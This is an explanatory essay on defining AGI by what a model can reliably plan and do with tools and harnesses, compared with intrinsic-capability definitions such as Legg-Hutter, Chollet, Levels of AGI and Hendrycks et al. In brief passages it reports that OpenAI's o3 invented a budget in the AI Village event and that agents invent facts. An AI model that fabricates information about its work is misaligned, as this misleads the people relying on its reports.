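# Defining AGI by reliable planning with suitable tools and environments

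## What does it mean to define AGI by reliable planning with tools?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that is competent at many kinds of work, rather than only at translating, playing chess or predicting the shapes of proteins. Nobody has settled what should count as AGI. *Artificial general intelligence*, a reference page from the engineering association IEEE, describes it as a research objective with no agreed test, and Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) observes that the term's meaning has shifted since only technical papers used it. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that for him personally "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither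 man gave a definition or a test.

The *tool-dependent definition* of AGI is based on what a system can reliably plan and carry out when it has good tools and somewhere to use them. It is a family of related proposals with no canonical author, and the proposals differ on important details. The rival *intrinsic-capability definition* counts only what a system can do without outside help made for the task.

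### One task, two set-ups

Suppose the task is to organise a two-day conference for 100 people on a budget of $20,000.

A language model on its own can only return text in response to a request. That text may be a very good plan for the conference, with a shortlist of halls, a timetable and a table of costs. But the model recalled the prices from its training data, so they may be years old, and it can't check whether the halls are available on those dates. It also can't book a hall or carry out the rest of the plan.

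In the second set-up, the same model is connected to a web browser, a calendar, a notes file and a small program that adds up costs and compares them with the budget. The model sends a search request, and the surrounding software runs it and returns the page. The model writes the price of a hall, $9,000, into its notes. The calendar shows a clash with a public holiday, so the model moves the date and checks the hall again. It adds $8,000 for catering and $4,500 for speakers' travel, and the program reports an overspend of $1,500. The model finds a cheaper caterer at $6,400, which brings the total to $19,900. The model itself is the same in both set-ups, but it now has current information, a memory that outlasts a single reply, and a signal when the plan has gone wrong.

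Something close to this has happened twice in the AI Village, a long-running experiment in which AI agents pursue open-ended goals with their own computers and a shared chat. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes the 2025 attempt, in which four agents with internet access, but no phone or money, tried to hold an event for 100 people. One of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a budget and started a venue search based on it. Another negotiated with a venue by email before learning that it cost $7,500. By day 20, the humans in charge had asked the agents to stop looking for a venue and pick a park. The event drew 23 people.

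In June 2026 the project gave a newer set of agents $1,000 and a week of an experienced event organiser's time, according to the opening message in AI Digest's *Organise an event!* (2026). The rest of that account is a language model's summary, which carries a warning about inaccuracies. According to the summary, the agents had a venue by the middle of the first afternoon, and 15 guests attended. The human organiser proposed the venue, signed the rental agreement and did the shopping, so it is hard to say who organised the event. The two attempts used different models, so comparing them doesn't show how much the money and the organiser contributed.

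### Model, harness, tool, environment

A *model* is the trained network that turns an input into an output. The *harness*, often called a scaffold, is the software around the model that feeds it context, keeps its memory, runs its tools and passes on its actions. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* describes the harness as the loop that calls the model, handles its tool calls and decides when to stop. A *tool* is an external program or resource that the model can call, such as the browser or the cost checker. The model, harness and tools together make up an *agent system*. The *environment* is whatever the agent system acts on and gets feedback from, which for the conference includes booking sites and speakers' inboxes. *Planning* means choosing a sequence of actions that should reach a goal, and revising it when results differ from what was expected.

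Engineers who test agents already test the whole system. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, notes that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. It also separates what an agent writes from the *outcome*, the final state of the environment. If an agent says it has booked a flight, success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database.

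Regulators need to distinguish models from systems for a different reason, to decide which company is responsible for what. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents to see how official texts make the distinction. They found that most of the wording traces back to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, which took its scheme from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on AI. In 2019 the OECD used "model" to mean a representation of the world outside the system, of the kind an agent consults before it acts. By 2024 it also used the word for the component that chooses the action.

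Sun and colleagues propose narrower definitions. A model is the trained parameters and the architecture needed to run them. A system is one or more models, an interface to an environment, and the configuration that connects these with any other components. A developer's standing instructions and a database that the model searches for documents are therefore outside the model, but a small trained add-on that adjusts the model's parameters is part of it. Sun and colleagues classify agents as systems, and in their view a model by itself cannot act on an environment. This agrees with Recital 97 of the European Union's AI Act, under which a model becomes a system only with further components such as a user interface. The European Commission applies the same reasoning to agents, though it concedes that the Act does not define "AI agent".

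Courts have had to work with this boundary. Sun and colleagues describe a 2025 case in which a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material for profit. The developers argued that the ability to write such material belonged to the language model they used, which another company had made. The court looked instead at their instructions to the model and their safety settings. Arguments about AGI raise the same problem, but over who or what gets credit for an ability rather than blame. The official terms don't resolve it, because Sun and colleagues leave open whether the tools available to an agent are part of the system.

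### Four open parameters

Under the tool-dependent definition, a model is AGI if it reliably plans and carries out a wide range of tasks when given suitable tools and a workable environment. Applying this definition to an actual system first requires four choices.

This definition requires someone to choose the tasks. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* adopts as its working standard an AI that matches most human experts at most of the intellectual tasks a person can do with a computer. The essay acknowledges that this leaves out physical work, dealing with other people, and most actual jobs, which only partly involve a computer. It would also leave out much of the work of organising a conference, such as negotiating with the caterer. IEEE's page, by contrast, defines generality as acquiring new skills efficiently and reasoning about unfamiliar situations, so a list of tasks that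 the builders knew in advance would not test for it.

The definition also depends on the required success probability. A system that successfully organizes half of the conferences it is assigned is impressive engineering, but few people would trust it with their money. The same system could meet the definition with a 50% threshold but not with a 99% one, and the result can also depend on whether it gets one attempt or several.

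It is harder to say which tools are *suitable*. A browser and a calendar seem acceptable, since human organisers use them too. A program that takes in the budget and guest list and returns a finished plan does not, because the model would only be passing on the program's work. The human organiser in the AI Village is a harder case, because she had the right to push back on the agents' proposals. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025), a paper on how to evaluate AGI, suggests testing a system with the tool removed. In its illustration, a system scores 80% at retrieving facts while those facts sit in its context window, the text it can read at one time. The score falls to 45% with a smaller window and 20% with none, so the high score depended on the window. The paper calls this *contortion*, and uses *compensation* for a tool that improves an ability the system already has. For the conference,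 the test would be how much sound planning remains without the cost checker. A defender of the tool-dependent definition can reasonably decline that test, since human planners also do worse without their spreadsheets.

The remaining parameter is who chooses or builds the tools. It might be the model itself, the company that sells it, an independent tester, or a specialist who knows exactly which task is coming. This parameter is easy to overlook, and omitting it probably does more harm than omitting any other.

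### One harness for everything, or one for each task

A little notation shows why. Let D be the set of tasks, each with its environment and its criterion of success. Let A be the set of admissible harnesses, with their tools included. Write S(M, H, d) for the probability that model M, running in harness H, succeeds at task d. At a threshold p, M qualifies if:

*there is some H in A such that, for every d in D, S(M, H, d) ≥ p.*

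"M qualifies" is shorthand for saying that the agent system made of M and H passes. The words "for every" set a stricter standard than averaging over the tasks would. With ten tasks and a threshold of 0.9, an average would let through a system that always succeeds at nine of them and never at the tenth.

The set A must be limited. If it includes a harness that doesn't use the model and forwards every request to human professionals, every model qualifies as AGI, even one that prints random letters.

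A subtler weakening comes from swapping the order of two phrases:

*for every d in D, there is some H in A such that S(M, H, d) ≥ p.*

In the original version one harness has to serve for all the tasks. In the swapped version each task may have a harness of its own. Any model that passes with one harness also passes with many, but the reverse fails, and two tasks are enough to show it. Let one task be to timetable 40 talks in five rooms so that no speaker has to be in two places at once, and let the other be to find the errors in a year of invoices. The model can do little more than copy details from a request into a form. An engineer builds a harness around a scheduling program, and a second engineer builds one around an accounting program. Suppose the success probabilities are these:

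| Harness | Timetable | Invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Built around the scheduling program | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Built around the accounting program | 0.05 | 0.95 |

At a threshold of 0.9, the model passes if each task can have its own harness and fails if both tasks must share one. But the model is equally weak in either case. Any generality the system has comes from the engineers, who understood timetables and invoices.

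Requiring a single harness doesn't fully solve this problem. A third engineer could put both programs into one harness and add a switch that picks between them. If the switch picks correctly 95% of the time, the combined harness succeeds at each task with probability 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.905, so the model still passes. Engineers with enough time can build such a harness for any short list of tasks known in advance. The order of the phrases therefore makes a real difference only when the builders must commit to a harness before they see the tasks, or when the tasks are so many and so varied that nobody could prepare for each.

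There is evidence that the competence of a harness's builder can affect a model's score. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) reports 72 runs in which AI systems built harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. The model scored higher with a harness in every run, by 0.275 on average, and the best harness raised its score from 0.489 to 0.912. The builder's capability and effort mattered more than the platform it worked on. The paper describes a capable builder as a "compiler of task competence", which does the structural reasoning once and leaves the small model to handle the remaining cases. Someone who saw only the final score could easily credit the small model with reasoning that a stronger one had done beforehand.

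A harness can improve what a model achieves without supplying expertise about the task. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) studies harnesses that call a fixed model repeatedly, storing state and using earlier answers to choose later queries. Its central claim is that a model that can execute each step may still be unable to represent the whole computation. In the experiments, the researchers combined a base model with a harness, in one case a backtracking algorithm, and trained a second model of the same size to reproduce what the combination did. A backtracking loop need not contain any knowledge of conferences or invoices, so it can extend what a model achieves on tasks that no engineer foresaw.

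The case also changes if the model builds its own tools. Given a plain harness with a browser, a file store and a place to run code, the model might find or write the scheduling program itself when faced with the timetable. The agent system would then have produced the program while working towards the goal, and the plain harness would be the single harness for every task, without anyone having to anticipate timetables.

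In the same notation, an intrinsic-capability definition roughly reduces A to a minimal interface that is the same for every task, and counts only the success the system achieves with that interface. This reduction can greatly lower the scores of even the strongest models. On ARC-AGI-3, where agents explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goals themselves, the AGI Society lists GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% in a standard harness and 99.9% in one that preserves its reasoning between requests.

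## Why define AGI by what an agent can do with its tools?

Someone who only wants work done will run GPT-6 Astra in whichever harness gets the most out of it. Pat Grady and Sonya Huang of the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital define AGI from roughly this point of view in their January 2026 essay for start-up founders, *2026*.

### The ability to figure things out

Grady and Huang define AGI as "the ability to figure things out," and they care more about whether a system can do this than how. They divide the ability into knowledge, reasoning and iteration. Knowledge comes from pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from text, and it made the original ChatGPT possible in 2022. Reasoning comes from letting a model compute for longer before it answers, which OpenAI's o1 introduced in late 2024. Iteration means working through many steps, noticing mistakes and deciding what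 to do next. They credit iteration to Claude Code and other coding agents, which they think crossed a threshold a few weeks before they wrote. An agent can't iterate without something to act on, so the definition involves tools. By April 2026, Huang was listing models, tools and harnesses as the ingredients of agents, according to Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026).

Their main example is a founder who asks an agent to find someone to run relations with software developers. The agent searches LinkedIn and gets hundreds of profiles, but job titles don't show who is good at the work. So it searches YouTube for conference talks, finds more than 50 speakers, and drops those whose Twitter accounts show little activity. It then looks for people who have been posting less recently, which might mean that they are tired of their jobs. Three candidates remain. One has just changed jobs and another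 runs a company that has just raised money, so the agent drafts an email to the third. The search takes 31 minutes. The agent is planning in the full sense, because it changes its method when the results are poor. But the story is better as an illustration than as evidence, because Grady and Huang don't say whether the candidate replied or whether the people posting less were in fact tired of their jobs.

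Grady and Huang take their evidence from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems and tracks the length of the tasks that agents can complete. They assumed that this length doubles about every seven months, and projected that agents would reliably complete day-long tasks by 2028, year-long tasks by 2034 and century-long tasks by 2037, measured by how long a human expert would take. They also estimated that the agents of January 2026 could work reliably for about 30 minutes. That estimate is awkward for their claim that AGI is already here, since few employers would hire a person they could rely on for only half an hour. Grady and Huang concede that agents invent facts, lose context and sometimes go confidently down the wrong path, but they call these failures "increasingly fixable".

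The essay describes two ways to fix an agent's failures. Reinforcement learning changes the model by rewarding successful attempts during training. Harness design works around the model's known limits, for instance by compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary. Both count equally under the definition. The essay's rough test of AGI is whether one can "hire" the agent, and its examples include OpenEvidence as a medical specialist, Harvey as a junior lawyer and Juicebox as a recruiter. Apart from general models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude, each product listed serves a single trade. The list therefore shows at most that each job has some harness that suits it. Harvey's makers knew in advance that it would face legal work, and nobody would expect it to recruit engineers.

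Grady and Huang say that they are investors, that they lack the "moral authority" to propose a technical definition, and that theirs won't settle philosophical debates. They don't say which of the listed products their firm, Sequoia, has funded. Fortune reported in February 2025 that Sequoia had led a $300 million round in Harvey, and Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Juicebox* announces that the recruiting company has joined its portfolio. Sequoia has also backed OpenAI since 2021 and was expected to invest in Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Law's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026). These investments don't make the definition wrong, but Grady and Huang stand to profit if customers believe that products already on sale are AGI, and they offer no independent test of those products.

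Another investor, NFX, proposes that AGI arrives when people stop auditing an AI's work and start relying on it. This is a weaker standard, because people may rely on a system whose mistakes they haven't noticed.

### Economically valuable work

Definitions based on usefulness are much older than these essays. An overview by METR cites one from 1997, which defined AGI as AI that could be used in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence, and that also rivaled the brain in complexity and speed. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", without comparing them to the brain.

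The Charter doesn't mention tools. The word "systems" could include them, and "highly autonomous" would presumably exclude an arrangement like the AI Village's 2026 event, which depended on a human organiser. But the Charter doesn't specify whether the humans in the comparison keep their usual software or may use AI assistants. A good AI assistant would make an accountant, for example, harder to outperform. It is also unclear whether one system must do most of the work or a thousand specialised ones could share it.

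These gaps once mattered financially. According to the commentary blog Tech Trenches (2026), under OpenAI's earlier deal with Microsoft, OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments would have ended when the company was judged to have reached AGI. The companies removed that condition in April 2026.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring what the Charter describes. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and a typical task takes an expert about seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals compared unlabelled work from a model and a human expert. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human 47.6% of the time.

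In these tests, OpenAI's models could search the web and run code, and OpenAI's researchers used Claude through its own app so that it could create and analyse files, so in practice they measured agent systems. They didn't set a score that would count as AGI, and their tasks leave out much ordinary work. Each task comes with full instructions and allows one submission, and none requires talking to other people or using a company's proprietary software. According to Tech Trenches, OpenAI published no GDPval result when it launched GPT-6 Astra, the model its president associated with AGI.

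### Why count the tools?

One argument is fairness. People get full credit for work they do with tools. If a conference organiser can keep the budget in a spreadsheet, it would be odd to compare their performance with that of an AI that isn't allowed one.

This works well for tools that both sides could use in the same way, but not for a tool that does the task itself, such as a calculator in an arithmetic test. People also learn to use unfamiliar tools. A new employee learns the firm's booking software in the first week, whereas an agent may need an engineer to connect it to the software and explain each command. So it is fairer to give an AI general-purpose tools and let it work out the rest. Philosophers who defend the extended mind thesis would go further and count some tools as part of the thinker.

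One reason to define AGI by what an agent can do with its tools is that agent systems, rather than bare models, take over jobs, cause accidents and make discoveries. The same model can have very different effects depending on who uses it. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT's typical power user uses seven times as much "thinking power" as the typical user, and can produce more valuable work as a result. Anyone deciding whether to deploy or regulate an agent needs to know what the whole system does.

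That is a good reason to measure agent systems, but a weaker reason to call what one finds *general intelligence*, because narrow software can have huge consequences too. A program that can only price airline seats affects millions of travellers. Consequences also depend on adoption, which Patwardhan and colleagues note took years or decades for electricity and computers. They measured capability directly because adoption lags behind it. If AGI required actual consequences, the same system could be AGI in a country where firms had bought it but not in a neighbouring country where they hadn't.

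A defender can reply that we should care about what the system *would* do if people deployed it. That can depend on where its ability comes from. If an employer switches from running conferences to running summer schools, an agent whose model can plan may adapt, while one that follows steps written by engineers will need new ones. A score for the whole system doesn't distinguish between these agents, so it isn't enough to forecast what agents will do to the economy.

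The remaining argument is that nobody uses a bare model. A language model's raw output is a set of probabilities for the next fragment of text, so even a simple chat needs software, called a harness, that picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats. Every published score is therefore for a model running in some harness, and scores vary between harnesses. Tech Trenches cites tests by the security company Endor Labs in which Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 59.8% for working code in the harness Claude Code and 72.6% in a rival, Cursor.

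The premise is a little exaggerated, since people put plain questions to models every day, and developers use models without tools for jobs such as sorting emails. Artificial conditions can also be informative. Physicists drop objects in vacuum chambers because removing the air shows the effect of gravity alone, and taking away a model's tools can likewise show what the model contributes. The argument does show that there is no special reason to treat performance with a minimal harness as a model's "true" ability, but its proponents still have to say which richer harness to use instead.

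### The same computer for seven models

One candidate is an ordinary computer. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, tested how much a computer improves a model's performance on work other than programming. They built a virtual Linux machine with internet access, Python and some standard scientific libraries. A model could use three tools: a terminal for running commands, a file editor, and a command for declaring the task finished. It could install almost any other software through the terminal. Each model issued a command, read the result and chose the next command, for up to 100 turns.

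The researchers compared each model's score with this set-up, which they call LLM-in-Sandbox, with its score when it simply wrote an answer. The tests covered competition mathematics, university physics, chemistry, medical questions, questions about long documents, and instructions with awkward constraints. The changes, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Maths | Physics | Chemistry | Biomedicine | Long documents | Instructions |
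|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking | +6.6 | +5.8 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.3 | +12.7 |
| GPT-5 | +10.1 | +4.8 | +0.5 | −6.8 | +0.5 | +7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | +7.9 | +7.6 | +1.1 | +2.8 | +3.0 | +14.4 |
| MiniMax-M2 | +5.0 | +5.5 | +14.4 | +2.0 | +6.2 | −11.7 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | +4.2 | +1.7 | +3.2 | −5.0 | +1.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | +15.5 | +5.0 | +5.3 | +3.8 | −0.7 | +5.6 |
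| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | −13.5 | +2.7 | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |

Cheng and colleagues overstate the gains of the strong models when they describe them as consistent across all the domains. Of the 36 results for the first six models, four are losses, and in biomedicine those models did slightly worse on average. Some of the gains are tiny, such as GPT-5's improvement in chemistry of about two questions out of 450. Still, the gains in mathematics and physics are hard to dismiss, because all six models improved in both.

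The records of individual runs show how the computer helped. In one chemistry task, a model had to predict the properties of molecules from their names alone. No engineer had set up the machine for chemistry, so the model itself worked out that it needed software to convert the names into structures. After a first package failed to load, it found and installed another that did the conversion. In another task, a model had to write three sentences of equal length with no words in common, and it wrote a program that searched through combinations until it found 363 candidates.

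The comparison changed more than the tools. Under the standard sandbox instructions, models had to write and run code rather than just think about the answer. That may have helped in mathematics and hurt on medical questions, which often require little computation. Models also often processed more text in the sandbox. DeepSeek went from about 3,600 tokens (fragments of text) per chemistry question to 22,000. Extra text can't explain everything, since Kimi improved in mathematics while using fewer tokens in the sandbox than without it. Models could also have looked up the answers online, so the researchers reworded the questions and checked a sample of the runs by hand.

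On long-document tasks, Claude scored 61.8% in the sandbox with the documents stored as files, only slightly more than the 60.5% it scored with no sandbox. It scored 11.9% in the sandbox when the documents were pasted into its prompt, probably because they left too little room for the work. The documents averaged about 100,000 tokens, and the whole run was limited to 131,072.

The study supports the claim that one general-purpose computer can help able models with several kinds of problem when the models choose their own software. It does not show that computers draw out general intelligence. The six main tests consisted of set problems with checkable answers, and none required a model to carry a plan through days of changing circumstances or deal with other people.

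The weakest model's results are at least as useful to the other side of the debate. Qwen3-4B had the same computer as the other models, but in four of six domains it did worse with the computer than without it. It took nearly twice as many turns as the stronger models and seldom used the files or ran calculations. Cheng and colleagues then trained it inside the sandbox on general tasks whose background documents it had to find among the files. Its mathematics score rose from 32.5% to 53.3% with the computer and from 46.0% to 51.0% without it. The computer hadn't changed, so the improvement came from a change in the model. A supporter of intrinsic definitions could fairly conclude that the computer mostly reveals an ability that a model either has or lacks.

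### Can the definition fail?

Suppose an agent fails to organise the conference. A defender of the tool-dependent definition can answer that its tools weren't suitable because it needed a better memory or a telephone line. If an engineer adds those and the agent fails again, there is always something else to add. This defence is possible because the definition requires only that *some* admissible harness would let the model succeed. One success would prove this, but no number of failures can disprove it while the list of admissible harnesses stays open. Grady and Huang's remark about fixable failures may well be true, but it has the same effect, because every failure is treated as something for harness engineers to fix and never as evidence against the claim that AGI is here.

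Fixing the tools in advance makes the definition testable. An aircraft also flies only under suitable conditions, but "can fly" is testable because the manufacturer states the runway length, fuel and maximum load beforehand. The maker of an agent could likewise publish the harness, tools, budget, number of attempts and required success rate before anyone reveals the tasks. The maker could not then excuse a failure by saying that the agent needed different conditions. However, the result would apply only to the published conditions. "AGI with a browser, a file store and a place to run code" is a different claim from "AGI with anything its maker can build", and a system might satisfy only the second.

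This answers the objection in principle, but the best-known proponents haven't adopted it. Neither Grady and Huang nor the Charter specifies a fixed set of tools or a success rate. Patwardhan and colleagues list the tools the models had, although these differed between companies. After seeing GPT-5's mistakes, they also improved its prompt, for example by telling it to check its layouts by turning files into images. The new prompt raised its win rate against the human experts by five percentage points. The advice is general enough that it probably isn't cheating, but a strict test would have required including it from the start.

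Cheng and colleagues come closest, giving all six subjects the same machine and the same three tools. But they didn't limit what other tools a subject could obtain through that access. A model with a terminal and the internet could in principle download a program that does the entire task, or pass the question to a stronger model. Cheng and colleagues also set no pass mark for AGI. A proponent who wanted a definition that could fail might start from their machine, state what a model may download and whom it may ask for help, and publish the pass mark before someone else chooses the tasks.

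## What do intrinsic definitions of AGI measure?

An intrinsic-capability definition is meant to avoid the argument over suitable tools by counting only what a system can do without help made for the task. Its supporters still have to decide what counts as part of the system and what counts as help, and the best-known definitions of intelligence and AGI based on a system's own abilities differ on this. A small memory test shows how much they differ.

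Suppose a tester tells an AI system on Monday what each of 20 conference speakers can and can't eat, then closes the session. On Tuesday the tester opens a new session and asks about each speaker. A model that keeps nothing between sessions gets 0 out of 20. The tester repeats the test with 20 different speakers, but gives the model a notebook, a plain file that it can write to on Monday and read on Tuesday. The model copies one entry wrongly and gets 19. In 2025, GPT-5 did score zero for retaining information between sessions.

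### Success in every environment

The most abstract definition is universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from an informal idea of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turn it into a formula:

*Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.*

The agent, π, is a rule that chooses each action based on the whole history of observations, rewards and actions. An environment, μ, returns an observation and a reward after each action. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, which never exceeds 1. E is the set of all such environments whose behaviour, including the probabilities of any chance events, a computer could calculate.

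K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum, so a 13-bit environment counts an eighth as much as a 10-bit one. Legg and Hutter want the measure to favour agents that prefer simple explanations. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 should expect 10, even though a more complicated rule fits the same numbers and gives 58 next.

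The score, Υ, is therefore a weighted total of expected reward. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would score very low because it would get almost no reward outside chess. Planning raises the score because some environments give more reward to agents that look ahead. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a much larger one. Climbing and then sliding gives more than five times as much reward as resting twice, but an agent that considers only the next reward will rest.

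The formula "places no limits on the internal workings of the agent", so a tester may count the model and its notebook as one agent. On the memory test, this agent gets 0.95 of the available reward, and the model without the notebook gets none. Legg and Hutter give similar examples. They describe a simple learner that keeps a table of what followed each observation and action, then extend the table to cover the last two steps. In an environment that rewards only switching between "up" and "down", the original learner can't learn to alternate, but the extended one can. They conclude that the extended learner is more intelligent in general. The formula gives the same score whether the table is stored in the agent's own memory or in a file.

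The tester could also treat the notebook as part of the environment. Then there is one agent, and the two versions of the test are two environments, both already in the sum. The model receives no reward in one and 0.95 in the other. The version with the notebook would probably take a slightly longer program to describe, and so count for slightly less. Universal intelligence then measures the model alone, including how well it uses whatever tools it finds. That is close to what a supporter of the tool-dependent definition wants.

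Nobody can calculate Υ for an actual system, because no program can compute K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls the measure unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly and offers a substitute. Legg and Hutter accept the limitation and compare intelligence with randomness, which mathematicians can define exactly although no finite set of tests can prove that a sequence is random. That's a fair defence of the formula as a definition, but people can't use it to settle an argument about GPT-6 Astra. The ranking of two agents can also depend on the programming language used to define K, although Legg and Hutter expect this to matter little for highly intelligent machines.

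### Charging for what the system was given

Universal intelligence takes no account of how an agent came by its abilities, apart from giving some credit for learning quickly within an environment. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) makes this the central issue. Chollet argues that developers can buy almost any level of skill at a particular task if they build in enough knowledge or supply enough training data. High skill may then reflect the developers' intelligence and effort. What he wants to measure is *skill-acquisition efficiency*, or how much skill a system gets out of what it starts with and what it experiences. In simplified form:

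*intelligence = the average, over a set of tasks, of (skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience).*

*Priors* are the relevant knowledge the system has before it encounters the task, including anything its developers built in. *Experience* is the relevant information it receives while learning the task. *Generalisation difficulty* is high when the final test requires much more than repeating what worked in training. Chollet's full formula also weights the tasks and averages over the possible courses of training. It measures information by program length, as Legg and Hutter do.

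Suppose two systems learn to timetable conferences equally well and are tested on equally unfamiliar conferences. If the first used 100 units of priors and experience and the second used 1,000, the first gets ten times the credit for that task.

Chollet's idea of *developer-aware generalisation* applies most directly to tools. A situation tests this kind of generalisation only if it is new to both the system and its developers. A scheduling program that an engineer adds to the harness for a timetabling test therefore counts as prior knowledge, whether it is stored in the model's parameters or in a separate file. Chollet doesn't need to ban such a program, because the formula already counts it against the system. A general notebook counts against the system much less, since it contains nothing about timetables or speakers.

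The system gets almost no credit for the memory test on this measure, with or without the notebook, because recalling a list requires almost no generalisation. The tester would have to change the task for the notebook to matter. For example, the model might see how an organiser seated the guests at several dinners, work out the unstated rules, and apply them to a new guest list the next day. If the model decided for itself to record the rules in a blank file, that would be part of what it had learned to do, but a developer's instruction to keep a table of guests who must not sit together would count among its priors.

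This is the most principled treatment of tools in any of these definitions, but it is hard to apply to a large language model, whose priors and experience include much of the internet. Nobody knows how many bits of that are relevant to seating plans. In practice, Chollet's approach is now used mainly as advice on designing tests, which should use unfamiliar tasks and assume only basic knowledge that people also have. The ARC-AGI series, including ARC-AGI-3, is based on that advice.

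### Ranking systems against people

Comparing a system with people avoids both infinite sums and estimates of prior knowledge. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), a Google DeepMind proposal, rates a system's *performance* by how it ranks among people and separately rates its *generality* as either narrow or general.

| Level | Name | Performance |
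|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled adult |
| 2 | Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3 | Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4 | Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5 | Superhuman | Better than all humans |

Morris and colleagues place AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, at the superhuman level among narrow systems. A general system would qualify for a level by reaching it on most of a broad set of mental tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. They expect the required share to be very high but below 100%, since people don't perform consistently at everything either, but they don't give a figure.

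Two of the six principles in "Levels of AGI" affect how tools are treated. "Capabilities, not processes" means that the way a system gets its result doesn't disqualify it, so a model that remembers by writing things down can still qualify. "Potential, not deployment" means that a system can qualify before anyone deploys it, whereas some other definitions require an actual effect on the economy. But "Levels of AGI" also calls for tests that reflect real conditions of use, where a system may perform below its potential. It rates the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert in theory and perhaps only Competent in practice, because most people couldn't write the prompts that produced its best images.

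Morris and colleagues explicitly leave open which tools the *people* in the comparison may use. They suggest that the useful safety comparison for a self-driving car may be a driver with modern driver-assistance technology, since few people will choose between a self-driving car and a car with no safety aids.

That choice can decide the result of the memory test. Suppose that the median skilled adult working from memory gets 9 out of 20, and that only one in a hundred gets more than 18. With pen and paper, most get all 20. The model scores 19 with its notebook, which makes it Exceptional if the people have no paper, but below the median, and so not Competent, if they do. Without its notebook the model scores 0, which is below Emerging, because even an unskilled adult remembers a few speakers.

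According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the scheme gives generality only two values, and they propose five degrees based on the number and variety of tasks an agent masters. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses how well different definitions could settle a dispute about AGI, gives the levels only partial credit for turning human percentiles into ratings. It adds that no institution has a fixed procedure for revising the levels or choosing the benchmarks.

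### Intelligence without autonomy

The same assessment praises Morris and colleagues for being explicit about autonomy. They put it on a separate scale, from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to a fully autonomous agent. More capable systems can be given more autonomy, but the people who deploy them may choose to give them less. So a system could reach a high level of AGI and still do nothing until someone asks it a question. OpenAI's Charter, which requires "highly autonomous systems", would exclude it.

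In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, Chen and colleagues argue that human-level intelligence is already here, and they don't require autonomy. They assess the whole range of things a system can do and compare it with what we accept as evidence of intelligence in people. They judge this evidence without a formula or pass mark.

If answering questions well is enough for AGI, a model doesn't need a browser or permission to book a hall. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls this kind of AI an oracle, which could provide superhuman insights while its operators keep it "boxed". Without counting tool use, Chen and colleagues conclude that current systems qualify as AGI. This is unusual in the debate about tools, where people often assume that counting only a system's own abilities is stricter and that current systems qualify only if they get credit for tools.

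They don't provide a way to score the memory test, but a system's failing it wouldn't automatically refute them. A person with severe amnesia would also fail, and might still reason well enough that nobody would call them unintelligent. The failure would be stronger evidence against a claim that the system could do most people's jobs, because most jobs require remembering what happened on previous days.

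### Ten abilities at ten points each

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, treat missing memory as a much more serious defect. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make that measurable, they take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built up from more than a century of statistical work on human ability tests. Each of ten broad abilities is worth 10 points, and 100 points is AGI. They scored two OpenAI models:

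| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

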